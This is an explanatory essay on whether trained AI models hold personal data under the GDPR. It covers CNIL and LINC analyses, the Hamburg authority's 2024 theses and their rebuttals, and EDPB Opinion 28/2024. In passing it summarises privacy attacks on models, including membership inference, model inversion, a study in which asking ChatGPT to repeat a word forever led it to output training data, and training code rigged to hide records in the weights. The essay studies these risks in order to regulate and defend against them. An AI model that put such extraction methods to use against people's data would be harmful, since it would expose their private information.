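# The CNIL and the question of whether AI models contain personal data

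## How a model can hold personal data, and the CNIL's first analyses (2022 to early 2024)

The Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL) is France's data protection authority and enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. Since 2022, the CNIL and its digital innovation laboratory, LINC, have published analyses of whether an AI model trained on information about people itself contains personal data. The GDPR does not explicitly answer this question.

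Nobody disputes that the GDPR applies when a hospital trains a model on patient files, because the training involves processing personal data. The dispute is about whether the resulting model, which is a file of numbers, also contains personal data. If it doesn't, the hospital can copy it, sell it or put it on the internet without a legal basis under the GDPR. If it does, keeping the file or sending it to someone else is "processing" in the legal sense, and each organisation that does either may need its own legal basis under Article 6. A company that downloads a free model could then become responsible for data about people it has never heard of.

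Those people might then have rights over the model, including access to their data (Article 15) and erasure (Article 17). In its later guidance, *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, the CNIL takes the view that people must be able to exercise their rights on the training dataset and also on the model, unless the model is anonymous. It concedes that exercising them on a model raises "particular and unprecedented difficulties".

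### Personal data, anonymity and the model

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Information can identify someone without including a name. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) gives the usual example of gender, job, postcode and age, which identify nobody individually but together may match a single entry in a public list such as an electoral roll.

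With unlimited money and time, an investigator could trace almost anything to somebody, so the GDPR limits who counts as "identifiable". Under Recital 26, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the GDPR's articles, a person is identifiable if the organisation holding the data, or anybody else, could identify them by means "reasonably likely to be used". Whoever applies this test must weigh objective factors, such as the cost of identification, the time it would take, the technology available and how that technology is developing. Information that does not relate to anyone identifiable by such means is anonymous, and the GDPR does not apply to it.

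Anonymity in this sense does not require zero risk. A file can stop being anonymous without being changed, because somebody has found a cheaper technique for identifying people in it. Since the test also counts the means available to other people, a developer cannot take a model outside the GDPR just by promising never to probe it.

In the notice to one of its software tools, the CNIL describes a neural network as layers of simple units ("neurons") joined by connections, each with a parameter or "weight". Training adjusts the weights until they capture the statistical distribution of the training data. The AI model consists of these weights and the architecture, meaning the number and kind of layers and the operations between them. An AI system is a model together with whatever makes it usable, such as a chat window or a filter that blocks certain answers. The difference matters for privacy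 because a filter can block an output without changing the weights. Someone who only has the chat window has to get past the filter, while someone who has the model file can run the model without it.

### How training data get into a model and out again

During training, a program gives the model an example, measures how far the model's output is from the right one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times. Most of what the weights capture this way is general, such as which word tends to follow which or what separates a tumour from healthy tissue. For this reason, the CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* describes a model as a statistical representation of the characteristics of its training database.

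Some training examples have no general pattern to capture, though. Suppose that a language model's training text includes the line "to reach Marie Delorme, call", followed by ten digits, and that the line appears on forty web pages. No rule of French or arithmetic predicts those digits. Training can reduce the error on that line only by changing the weights so that those digits, in that order, become the likely continuation. This is memorisation, in which the parameters retain information about particular training examples. The model can then output the phone number, although nobody who opened the model file would find it there, because the effect is spread over many weights that also serve other purposes.

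A generative model, one that produces text or images, sometimes outputs content taken directly from its training data. CNIL's *Foray into the security toolbox of large language models (1/2)* uses the standard name for this, regurgitation. It can happen in ordinary use, and the user may not have wanted the content or even recognise it. Deliberately obtaining training data is called extraction. Both reveal the content itself, such as a phone number, but they differ legally in the effort required. Regurgitation in everyday use takes no special means, so the developer has little to argue under Recital 26, whereas extraction takes money and skill, which the assessor must weigh under that recital.

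In model inversion, the attacker works backwards from a model's outputs to the kind of input that would produce them, and recovers only a typical or average member of a category. How much this reveals depends on the category. An average picture of a cat is not personal data, but in a face recognition model each category is one person, so the average image is a portrait of that person.

Membership inference reveals the least, only whether a record the attacker already holds was in the training set. Models generally perform better, and with more confidence, on examples from their training data than on new ones, so unusual confidence about a record suggests that it was in the training set. The attacker learns no new content, so it may seem odd to call this a leak.

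*Sécurité des systèmes d’IA* (2022), a dossier by the CNIL's LINC, shows how learning that someone's record was in the training data can reveal sensitive information about them. Its example is a study that uses an AI system to set the difficulty of a game for people with Alzheimer's disease. Because every patient in the training data has Alzheimer's, an attacker who establishes that a neighbour's record was included also learns the neighbour's diagnosis. Domingo-Ferrer makes the same point in general terms and adds that the disclosure happens even if the training data have no column for the disease. Deleting the diagnosis from every record would not help, because the data would still include only people with the disease.

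### What a membership test proves

A hint is not proof, and a single accuracy figure is a poor measure of its strength. In an invented example, an attacker has two tests available and 100,000 candidate records, 1,000 of which (1%) were in the training set.

| | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious test (flags 10% of members, 0.1% of non-members) | 100 | 99 | about 50% |
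| Loose test (flags 60% of members, 40% of non-members) | 600 | 39,600 | about 1.5% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. If *p* is the share of candidates who are members, *t* the share of members that the test flags and *f* the share of non-members that it flags, a flagged candidate is a member with probability *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The loose test catches six times as many members as the cautious one. On a sample of half members and half non-members, it would also be right more often, 60% of the time against about 55%. But it is almost useless against any one person, because a flag raises the chance that a given neighbour was in the data only from 1% to 1.5%. The cautious test misses nine members in ten, but a flag from it raises that chance from 1% to 50%. If the attacker already had other reasons to put the chance at 50% (perhaps the neighbour had mentioned visits to that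 hospital), a flag from the cautious test would raise it to 99%.

A developer who reports only that "membership attacks are 55% accurate" may therefore be describing a model that exposes almost nobody, or one that badly exposes a few people. The important figure is how many members a test identifies with almost no false alarms.

Domingo-Ferrer thinks the worry is overblown for a different reason. He argues that unless the training data cover an entire population, a person can always plausibly deny being in them, because the matching record might belong to someone else with the same age, job and postcode. If the data cover everybody, the attacker already knows the person is in them, and learns something new only if all the matching records share the same sensitive value. Few real datasets meet these conditions, and a developer can make them even less likely to hold by training on a sample.

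This works well for tables with a few coarse columns. It works less well when the record is a genome, a face or a long letter, because no similar record exists that could explain the result instead. It is also not clear that the law requires the certainty he demands. Recital 26 concerns the means people are likely to use, and an employer or insurer who is 90% sure of a diagnosis can do a lot of harm. In the Alzheimer's case, the remaining deniability comes from the test's false alarms, so it has to be measured for each model, with numbers like those in the table.

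### LINC's dossier of April 2022

The dossier that contains the Alzheimer's example was the first long treatment of the subject by LINC, the CNIL's laboratory. Its three articles on the security of AI systems present a catalogue of attacks, a method of risk analysis and a list of good practices. The catalogue divides attacks into three families: manipulation, infection and exfiltration. Manipulation attacks feed a working system misleading inputs, such as a road sign altered so that a car misreads it. Infection attacks corrupt the system's training. Exfiltration attacks steal information, and this family, which includes membership inference, model inversion and model extraction, is the one that bears on personal data.

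In the dossier, "model extraction" means copying the model itself by querying it many times, which mostly threatens trade secrets. The dossier puts extraction of training data under model inversion, as if they were the same thing. The two overlap in face recognition, for the reason given above, but inversion recovers an average, while extraction of training data can recover a credit card number verbatim.

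LINC ran no experiments for the dossier and relied on academic work. On membership inference, it cited successful attacks on genomes (Homer and colleagues, 2008), Texas hospital discharge records (Shokri and colleagues, 2017), taxi and metro journeys, faces, and text. The attack on journey data worked on heavily aggregated figures, even after their publishers had applied the usual remedy of adding carefully measured random noise, called differential privacy. LINC wrote that such attacks are probabilistic and never give certainty about a particular record, but that they do significantly better than chance, and that an attack developed on one system can carry over to another.

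The dossier's discussion of inversion relied on two studies by Fredrikson and colleagues. In 2014 they used patients' demographic information to obtain genetic information about them from a model that predicted doses of an anticoagulant. In 2015 they reconstructed recognisable faces from a face recognition system that returned a name and a confidence score. The face result is better evidence that a model holds data about the people it was trained on. The genetic result is more ambiguous, because a general link between dose and genes could support the same guess about a patient who never took part in the study. That would be a privacy problem caused by prediction, but it would not show that the parameters contained anyone's record. For language models, LINC cited the recovery of specific credit card and social security numbers, and a finding that at least 0.1% of the texts GPT-2 generated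 contained long passages copied from its training documents.

LINC also noted in the dossier that the parameters of some older kinds of algorithm include raw training data, as with k-nearest neighbours (k-NN) and support vector machines (SVMs). A k-NN model classifies a new case by looking up the most similar old cases, so it has to keep the old cases. An SVM draws a boundary between two categories and keeps the training examples closest to that boundary. Anyone who has the file for such a model therefore has some of the training records without needing an attack, and if those records are about identifiable people, the model clearly contains personal data. LINC also cited Song and colleagues (2017), who showed that a dishonest supplier of training code could rig it so that the finished model carried training data in recoverable form. This requires malice, but it shows that weights can store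 records.

In April 2022, LINC was not very worried about these attacks. It reported that experts still considered them relatively theoretical and complicated to carry out, and that attackers seldom attempted exfiltration, according to the Israeli security company Adversa. It still wanted organisations to prepare, because AI was spreading into sensitive uses and more people were becoming able to mount an attack. It cited a survey of 28 organisations in which 25 did not know how to secure their AI systems.

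The sceptics have a case, but it is weaker for language models. Domingo-Ferrer cites a review of membership attacks on predictive models which set four conditions: the model must not be overfitted (tuned so closely to its training examples that it does badly on new ones), it must be accurate enough to be worth attacking, the attack must be reliable, and its computing cost must be reasonable. None of the attacks in the review met all four. He also argues that rebuilding an unknown record by trying every possibility is like guessing a cryptographic key, and is hopeless once the record holds 64 bits of information or more. But the review covered models that classify, not models that write, and the comparison with keys assumes the attacker has no clue which possibilities are likelier. A language model that has memorised a number gives it a higher probability than the alternatives, which an attacker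 can use to narrow the search.

The CNIL has continued to rank these attacks below ordinary break-ins. In its guidance *Ensuring the security of an AI system's development*, it places the most likely risks in other components, such as backups and interfaces, and notes that exploiting a software flaw can be an easier way to get the training data than membership inference. That is sound advice for a security manager deciding what to fix first, but it does not settle the model's legal status. Someone who downloads a published model has no access to the developer's backups, so the question under Recital 26 is what they can reasonably get from the model alone.

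### One sentence in a self-assessment guide

The dossier treated all this as a matter of security. The CNIL made the legal point separately, in a self-assessment guide for organisations that build or use AI. The English version of the guide's security sheet, CNIL's *Securing the processing* (2022), is dated 12 September 2022, eleven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

According to the sheet, the parameters and models that result from training "can be considered as personal data" in some cases, and the organisation must then adapt its security measures. If the developer trained the model on personal data, the sheet's questions include whether anyone has studied the risk of re-identification or membership inference, whether the parameters are then personal data, and whether they are protected well enough for the GDPR. The developer should also ask whether the parameters contain samples of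 the training data, as happens with some clustering algorithms (methods that sort records into groups) that record certain key examples and build on them.

The sheet is clear enough on the principle that parameters can be personal data and that a developer who trained on personal data has to check whether they are. The CNIL offered no evidence for this in the sheet, though its own laboratory's dossier supplied some. The sheet describes two routes by which a model can be personal data. The first, samples inside the parameters, gives a clear answer. The second depends on a risk study, and the CNIL did not specify how much risk is enough. A developer who had run both tests in the table above could not tell from the sheet which result mattered. The lack of a threshold fits the guide's format, a list of questions that organisations ask themselves and whose answers the CNIL does not collect.

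### Machine unlearning

If a model does hold personal data, someone will eventually ask for their data to be removed. Deleting the person's record from the training dataset does not change the model's weights. *Teaching Machines to Unlearn* (2020), a post on cleverhans, a blog about security and privacy in machine learning, had noted that a model may memorise information from people's data and that it is then unclear how to delete it. The sure remedy is to retrain the model without the record, but doing this each time one person objects can be very expensive for a large model. Research on machine unlearning looks for less expensive ways to remove the data.

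LINC addressed the subject as early as January 2022. *AI System Security* (Vallet, 2022), an article that became part of the April dossier, linked it to the GDPR's right to object and mentioned an approach called SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated". The developer splits the training data into separate shards, trains a small model on each in isolation, and combines the models' answers. The developer trains each model on its shard one slice at a time and saves a copy of the model before adding each slice. When someone asks for erasure, the developer finds the shard that contains the person's record, returns to the copy saved before the record was added, and retrains from there without it. The other models don't need retraining because they were not trained on that record.

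Vallet described such methods as only beginning to appear, and said their main limitation was that the developer has to organise the training to suit them from the start. SISA cannot be applied to a model already trained in one piece, which is how developers usually train large language models.

On 26 May 2023 the CNIL's laboratory, LINC, published an article on machine unlearning, *Understand machine unlearning: anatomy of a goldfish*. Although ChatGPT had been public for six months and LINC had published a dossier on generative AI in April, the article opens by noting that the risks AI models pose to training data are still under study. That is more tentative than the self-assessment guide of September 2022. The caution matters in practice because the GDPR requires a developer to erase something from a model only if the model holds personal data. A developer who receives an erasure request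 therefore has to settle that point before choosing an unlearning method.

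## The Hamburg authority's argument that language models store no personal data (July 2024), and the replies

The CNIL's self-assessment guide left it to developers to work out whether their models held personal data. In Germany, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (HmbBfDI, or the Hamburg authority) gave a flat answer for language models: they never do. Its opinion carried some weight, because Meta has an office in Hamburg and the authority is its local supervisor. The argument appears in HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a discussion paper of 15 July 2024, which has three theses:

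1. Storing a language model is not "processing" under the GDPR, because the model contains no personal data.
2. People's rights of access, rectification and erasure do not reach the model, though they do cover the input and output of an AI system built on it.
3. Developers who train on personal data must comply with the GDPR, but a violation during training does not make later use of the model unlawful.

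On this view, if a company's chatbot produces a false statement about a customer, the customer can demand a correction of the output, but not of the weights. The other two claims depend on the claim about storage. If the model contains no personal data, there is nothing in it to erase on request, and a developer who trained it unlawfully passes no unlawfully obtained data on to users.

### From "Mia Müller" to a set of numbers

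Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are usually shorter than a word and longer than a letter, and gives each one a number. HmbBfDI uses the example "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied"), which becomes "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel", "ogen" and a full stop. The token "ogen" also appears in "personenbezogen" ("relating to a person"). During training, the model learns how tokens relate to each other, for example that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he", which would form "Mühe" ("effort"). This is a pattern in written German, and the authority considers that it contains no information about a woman called Mia Müller.

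HmbBfDI also rejects a comparison with encryption. An encrypted file contains the whole original, which the right key can recover, but no key can restore all of a language model's training data. In the authority's view, the model generates its output anew each time rather than looking it up.

Information is personal data only if it "relates" to a person, and HmbBfDI looks at examples that the EU Court of Justice has accepted. An IP address links online activity to a device and so to its user, an exam script shows how well a candidate performed, and a vehicle identification number leads to a car and indirectly to its owner. The authority describes all of these as placeholders for a specific person, or for something belonging to one, and finds that neither tokens nor the learned relations between them are such placeholders.

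If the information in the model doesn't relate to anybody, the Recital 26 test doesn't apply, and it doesn't matter how effective the attacks become.

The Danish data protection authority had taken a similar position to Hamburg's in October 2023, when it told public bodies that a model is merely the result of processing personal data. It compared a model to a statistical report, which is not personal data if it contains only aggregate figures and conclusions.

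### Does it matter that the text is in pieces?

Cutting text into tokens loses nothing, since the same software turns the numbers back into letters. An ordinary text file also consists of codes for single characters, and it may well be about Mia Müller even though no single "M" in it is. Under the GDPR, whether data is personal does not depend on its format. *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), by David Rosenthal of the Swiss law firm VISCHER, appeared the same week as the Hamburg paper and ends with ten objections to it. One is that a scanned CV saved as a JPEG is plainly personal data, although the file contains only numbers describing pixels and a person needs software to read it. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) make the same point about MP3 and PDF files in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*.

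Training does lose most of the text. *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026) reports that Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 60 terabytes of text. The model, at two bytes per parameter, takes up about 140 gigabytes, so it can't contain everything it was trained on. VISCHER agrees with Hamburg to the extent that most personal details in the training data do not survive.

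But Hamburg has to show that nobody can recover any of the training data, not only that nobody can reconstruct all of it, because one recoverable phone number is enough for the GDPR to apply. Nolte and colleagues cite estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training data word for word. The rate for Llama 3 may be different, but 0.1% of its 15 trillion training tokens would still be 15 billion tokens. They also report that larger models memorise more, and that models are more likely to memorise passages that appear often in the training data. People about whom a lot has been written are therefore the most exposed.

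Nolte and colleagues tried to show directly that a fact about a person is stored in the weights. They gave GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, the words "The last name of the president of the USA is", and it answered "Trump". They then used an editing method called MEMIT to change the weights so that the model answered "Macron" to the same prompt. Its answer to an unrelated question about the Eiffel Tower did not change, but it still answered "Trump" when they asked about the US president in different words.

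The experiment weakens one of Hamburg's supporting claims, that nobody can adjust particular parameters without risking the whole model. It did so for one fact, though it checked for wider effects with only one control question. It is weaker evidence about ordinary people, since the name it tested is perhaps the most written-about on the internet. The edit also failed when the question was reworded, because the old answer was evidently stored in more than one place or form. That makes the method less promising for honouring erasure requests.

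### Does information have to be a record to "relate" to someone?

Hamburg wrongly compares single tokens with whole exam scripts. A whole script relates to the candidate even though its individual letters do not. In the exam case (*Nowak*, 2017), the Court held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them, which is much broader than Hamburg's "targeted association". VISCHER objects that Hamburg considers only tokens and their embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them) and ignores the many further layers in which a model combines them. Rosenthal adds that Article 4(1) mentions identifiers as one way of linking information to a person but does not require one.

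Rosenthal argues that the prompt is the link. GPT-4o reliably answers "14 June 1946" when asked for Donald Trump's birthday, without any trick or attack, so in his view the connection between name and date must be in the model. Nolte and colleagues answer the Danish comparison in a similar way. A statistical report gives every reader the same averages, whereas anyone can query a language model with a person's name. A table of average incomes that returned Marie Delorme's salary when a reader typed in her name would no longer contain only averages.

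Hamburg's remark that models generate their output afresh, by probability, doesn't show that they store no personal data. Nolte and colleagues point out that personal data need not be accurate, since a blurred photograph can still identify someone. Rosenthal gives the example of an employer who logs activity by IP address. The log still relates to the employee even if somebody else occasionally uses the employee's computer.

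Because a model's output is probabilistic, however, a date of birth it produces may be memorised or guessed, and the output alone doesn't show which. VISCHER proposes asking the question in several ways and at several "temperatures" (a setting that controls how random the choice of the next token is) and checking whether the answer stays the same. Rosenthal tried this in German on GPT-4o, asking for the birthday of Max Schrems, the Austrian privacy campaigner. At temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 the model gave three different days, all in October 1987. A reworded question gave a fourth day. Rosenthal concluded that the model had stored the month and year but not the day. When the question used the full first name, "Maximilian", the model gave 11 October fairly consistently.

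This is a useful way to catch guesses, but it is much less convincing as proof that something is *not* in a model. In the Schrems example, someone who had tested only "Max" would have concluded that the day was absent, yet the longer name produced a stable answer. (Rosenthal leaves open whether any of the dates is right.) A handful of prompts about one public figure can't show how often this happens, but a regulator deciding whether a model is anonymous should worry about the names that testers didn't think to try.

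Rosenthal argues that whether a language model contains personal data depends on who has the model and what they are reasonably likely to ask it. A firm that only uses a model to edit its product descriptions has no reason to ask about anybody's birthday, so for that firm the model is like an encrypted file without the key. He thinks many uses of language models, perhaps most, involve no personal data in the model.

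That is sensible for the firm, but it works less well for a developer who offers a chatbot to the public or puts the weights online, because users may ask anything. Rosenthal accepts that such a provider must expect questions about public figures but thinks it need not expect questions about everyone else until they occur. This seems optimistic, because people often look up landlords, job applicants and old classmates, and a chatbot is an obvious place to do it.

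### How much effort does extraction take?

HmbBfDI also makes a fallback argument, in case tokens can relate to a person. Under the Court's case law, a means of identification does not count if the law prohibits it or if it takes disproportionate time, money and labour. The authority argues that both exclusions apply to extraction. An attacker needs expertise that the average user lacks. The attacker also needs the original training data, which developers rarely publish, to tell a memorised passage from an invented one. And getting around a developer's safeguards could be an offence under section 202a of the German Criminal Code.

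In the best-known experiment challenging HmbBfDI's argument, Nasr and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it began to output passages from its training data instead, and the researchers collected more than 10,000 of them for about $200 in queries. HmbBfDI replies in a footnote that the $200 leaves out the researchers' expertise, time and pay, and the work of comparing the output with nine terabytes of text.

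The point is fair about the resources the study needed, but those are a poor guide to what it takes to find someone's phone number. The researchers needed the nine terabytes to prove to other scientists that the passages came from the training data, whereas a stalker can check a phone number by calling it. Inventing an attack also takes much more work than copying one from a published paper. Hamburg answers that developers improve their safeguards after an attack is published. That may be true for a chatbot, but a developer can't patch a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. It is also hard to see which safeguard a person would unlawfully bypass by running such a model on their own computer.

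Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, the developer's means of identifying people count too, and the developer has the training data. The obstacle Hamburg relies on most therefore doesn't exist for the developer, which is the only organisation certain to hold the model.

Hamburg also describes reproduction of training data as something seen in fine-tuned models, meaning ones given further training for a particular task, but it has been documented more widely. *AI hot mess* (2025), by Paulina Jo Pesch, a law professor at Erlangen, lists extractions from GPT-2 in 2021, from several models including Llama-65B in 2023, and from GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude in 2025. The extracted data included personal contact details. Pesch had argued with Böhme as early as 2023 that language models can be personal data. In *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI*, a submission of August 2025, Pesch adds that with a chatbot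 a prompt as simple as "Who is ..." can be enough. For models open to the public, Pesch considers the identification of at least some people highly likely or even certain, if only because privacy researchers keep attempting it and succeeding.

Pesch concedes that nobody can yet extract training data from language models efficiently and systematically, and that a model from which some data can be extracted may still be anonymous if identification isn't reasonably likely. Pesch also accepts that a company using a ready-made model for a narrow task will not usually add much to the risk. These concessions fit with Domingo-Ferrer's doubts about how worrying the attacks are in practice. But they are reasons to examine each model and each use, which Hamburg argued was unnecessary.

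HmbBfDI writes in a footnote that membership inference attacks show only how probable it is that a record was used in training, not whether the model stores it. This is right about the text of the record, and VISCHER likewise treats these attacks as a threat to the confidentiality of the training data and not as a test of what the model contains. But if a model behaves measurably differently towards a record because it was trained on it, then the weights carry at least a trace of that fact. In LINC's example of the Alzheimer's study, learning that a patient's record was in the training data reveals the patient's diagnosis. HmbBfDI doesn't consider in its footnote whether this trace might itself be information relating to a patient.

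The claim that *no* language model stores personal data is wrong, because one stable, correct answer about one identifiable person is enough to refute it. Hamburg's argument supports only a reasonable suspicion that most models reveal very little about most people to most users.

Hamburg's thesis about unlawful training is also weakened, but only partly. Rosenthal agrees with Hamburg that a developer's breach doesn't make everything a later user does with the model unlawful. But the breach can continue if the later user is still processing the same personal data, which depends on what remains of that data in the model.

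### The hearing in Cologne

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities agree on common interpretations of the GDPR, declined to treat models trained on personal data as automatically anonymous. On 22 May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne heard the Hamburg authority in a case about Meta's announced plan to train its AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. The consumer protection agency of North Rhine-Westphalia had asked the court to stop the training (case 15 UKl 2/25).

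According to Pesch, the authority expressly abandoned its 2024 view at that hearing, voiced serious concerns about Meta's plan and announced an urgency procedure against the company. Pesch did not attend and relies on matching accounts from two people who did, one on the plaintiff's side and the other an independent observer. The official minutes, three pages for six hours, record that the authority made a statement but not what was in it.

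The court refused to stop Meta on 23 May, and the authority dropped its plan four days later, citing the need for a consistent European position. Its notice to the public that day, HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), warns that training data are "irrevocably incorporated" into AI models and that their influence cannot be removed. This seems to conflict with the authority's 2024 argument that training removes every reference to individuals, but it does not retract that argument. Data can influence a model without being recoverable from it, and the authority does not say in the notice whether models contain personal data.

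HmbBfDI comes closest to an official answer in its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*. It writes that the Board's opinion "ersetzt" (replaces) the Hamburg theses, which it now describes as a stimulus for the debate. It doesn't call them wrong or mention a change of mind in Cologne. The claim that it expressly reversed its position therefore rests on Pesch's two sources, and the authority itself confirms only that it now applies the Board's opinion.

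In practice, Hamburg's position may not have changed much. The annual report compares the model to an engine and the AI system to the vehicle around it, and attributes the risk to people mainly to the system. In its review of LLMoin, a text assistant for public administration, completed in October 2025, HmbBfDI examined whether filters and standing instructions to the model limited the extraction of personal data, and found them sufficient for a tool with a restricted group of internal users. Objections to the use of personal data, and requests to correct or erase it, are handled by means such as a list of blocked content, without changing the model's weights.

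### The federal consultation

On 10 July 2025, Germany's Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (BfDI) opened a public consultation on the question. It started from the premise that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data (BfDI, 2025). By the end of August, the BfDI had received 30 responses it could evaluate, more than half of them from business. Two of its staff, Bortnikov and Gosten, presented the results in January 2026.

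One sixth of respondents said that language models are always anonymous, one sixth said that they never are, and the other two thirds wanted a risk-based assessment of each case. On the risk of extraction, 37% called it real or high, 27% called it low, 16% thought that security measures reduce it, and 11% said that it varies. The other 9% said that extracted data are not personal, because the model generates them anew. The respondents chose to write in, and many of them sell or use the technology, so their opinions don't show how often extraction succeeds.

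Others kept making Hamburg's argument after Hamburg stopped supporting it. The industry association Bitkom insisted in *Datenschutzkonformer Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025) that models are not databases and that training is meant to learn patterns. One public body wrote that developers break the training data into tokens, and that the resulting model is a mathematical abstraction and always anonymous. Bortnikov and Gosten noted that this group of answers contradicts the Board's opinion.

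## From the CNIL's questionnaire to the Board's Opinion 28/2024 (June to December 2024)

When the Hamburg paper appeared, the CNIL was already consulting the public on the same question. On 10 June 2024 it had published seven draft how-to sheets on developing AI systems and a separate questionnaire on how the GDPR applies to AI models. The CNIL wrote in its English announcement, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), that models can memorise some of their training data, and that the GDPR could therefore apply to them even where the risks to people are limited. The consultation closed on 1 October.

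The CNIL published a summary of the replies a year later in *Questionnaire sur l’application du RGPD aux modèles d’IA* (2025). The central question took as given that a model had memorised personal data, which Hamburg denied, and asked whether merely holding that model amounts to storing personal data. The CNIL offered two possible answers. On the narrow one, the GDPR applies only to a generative model that is likely to regurgitate the data when prompted. On the broad one, it also applies to a model that never reveals the data in normal use but from which an attacker could extract them. On the narrow answer, a hospital model that outputs only "tumour" or "no tumour" would fall outside the GDPR, even if an attacker could easily work out whose files the hospital had used.

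### Six draft criteria and 27 replies

The CNIL was also considering whether to spare low-risk models a full analysis. It proposed six warning signs, and a model that showed none of them would count as low-risk:

- training data that identify people, such as names, faces, addresses or dates of birth
- rare or outlying records
- duplicated records
- a large number of parameters relative to the volume of training data
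- the model's function (generative or predictive, for example)
- overfitting

The fourth sign is a large number of parameters relative to the number of training examples, which gives the model room to store individual examples rather than having to summarise them. Respondents who ranked the criteria put identifying data first and outliers last. Several objected that, without a threshold for each criterion, nearly every model trained on personal data would need the full analysis. They seem right, since some overfitting always occurs and most large datasets contain duplicates.

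The questionnaire drew 27 replies: 17 from companies, four from professional bodies, two from public administrations, two from civil society associations, one from a legal academic and one from a group of academics. Sixteen of the people who filled it in had legal jobs and none had a technical job in information security, although many questions were about attacks. The replies are therefore better evidence of what businesses wanted than of how well extraction works.

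The CNIL asked whether a test result could serve as a threshold, above which a model would count as personal data. Five respondents said no, because they thought the tests were not robust enough and any threshold would depend on the model and on how much personal data had gone into it. Four said yes, and suggested using differential privacy or a maximum success rate for attacks. A maximum rate could hide a few badly exposed people, just as average accuracy does for membership inference.

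Many respondents also doubted that tests could ever show a model to be anonymous. The tests are mock attacks. A successful attack proves there is a risk, but a failed one may only mean that the tester tried the wrong attack. Developers might also tune their models to pass, especially if the tests were public. Other respondents would rely on the tests for now and reclassify a model if somebody later found a flaw.

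Some respondents cited the Hamburg paper and agreed with it. One argued that leaving models outside the GDPR would open no gap, because the law would still cover training and use. But someone can copy a model file and pass it on without training or using the model. The CNIL's summary did not name the respondents, but a think tank, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), took a similar position in its comments, *How-to sheets on the development of artificial intelligence systems (second series)*. CIPL welcomed Hamburg's separation of the model from the training data and wrote that the name "Antoine Martin" may not exist as such inside a model. Unlike Hamburg, it left open whether models can contain personal data.

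Several other respondents would apply the GDPR whenever a model could regurgitate personal data or somebody could extract them from it. One proposed presuming that the GDPR applies unless the developer can show there is no such risk. The Board eventually took a position close to this.

### The Irish request

On 4 September 2024, while the French consultation was still open, the Irish data protection authority asked the Board for a formal opinion. Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, which makes the Irish authority their lead supervisor. It told the Board that the national authorities had no common position, and asked four questions. Does a model trained on personal data always fall outside the definition of personal data? How can a developer justify training on the basis of legitimate interest? How can an organisation justify using the model on that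 basis? If the training was unlawful, how does that affect later use of the model?

The EDPB had eight weeks to answer, but its chair extended the deadline because the subject was complex. It adopted *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* on 17 December 2024.

### When a model is anonymous

A model built to provide personal data about the people in its training set cannot be anonymous. The Board's examples are a model fine-tuned on recordings of somebody's voice to imitate it, and a model designed to answer questions about a specific person using data from its training.

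Most models have no such purpose, but the Board considers that personal data may still remain "absorbed" in their parameters. If anyone can obtain the data by means reasonably likely to be used, the model is not anonymous. The Board concluded that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous". The phrase is ambiguous in English, but the Board means that some are anonymous and some are not, so an authority has to assess each one. The CNIL later put it more strongly, writing in its July 2025 announcement, *AI* (2025), that according to the Opinion the GDPR "often applies" to such models, although the Board gave no estimate of how often.

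For a model to be anonymous, two likelihoods must both be insignificant for any person whose data the developer used in training:

1. the likelihood that someone using reasonable means could extract personal data directly from the model, including probabilistically
2. the likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, intentionally or not

Direct extraction mainly concerns people who have the model file and can deduce data from it with little or no querying, while a chatbot's users rely on queries. Since the Board counts both accidental disclosure of personal data and deliberate attempts to obtain it, its test matches the broad answer in the CNIL's questionnaire.

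The words "for any data subject" make the test strict, because the likelihood of obtaining personal data has to be insignificant for every person, not just on average. Suppose a developer trains a model on records about a million people, and an attacker can reliably recover the phone numbers of ten of them and nothing about the others. The average risk is one in 100,000, but recovery is close to certain for those ten people, so the model fails the test.

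The EDPB gives no figure for "insignificant". It takes the word from a line of EU Court of Justice case law that includes the 2016 *Breyer* judgment. Hamburg relied on the same case law for its fallback argument about disproportionate effort and illegal means. The Board does not say whether an illegal attack counts. In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues at the law firm Bird & Bird ask how an attack on a model can be a "legal means" in the sense of *Breyer*. They also point out that the test causes problems for any model that returns information about public figures.

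Recital 26 lists factors such as cost, time and technology, and the Board adds some that are specific to models. An authority looks at the training data, the model and the training procedure, the setting in which the developer releases the model, and any additional information an attacker might have or could get. It also has to consider anyone who might get the model without the developer intending it, for instance after a leak.

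Whether a model counts as anonymous can therefore depend on who has access to it. An unknown number of people can try unknown methods on a public model, while only employees can query an internal one, so an authority may accept less testing for the internal model. The same weights might be anonymous inside a company and become personal data once the company publishes them. The Board also wants authorities to consider direct access to the model, where a chatbot's filters offer no protection.

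### The evidence a developer needs

The Board expects almost every model to need a thorough evaluation. Under European guidance from 2014, a dataset is anonymous if nobody can single out a person in it, link records about the same person or infer information about anyone. If any of these is possible, the authority has to examine the risk of identification in detail. AI models rarely contain separate records to single out or link, but they often allow inference, including membership inference.

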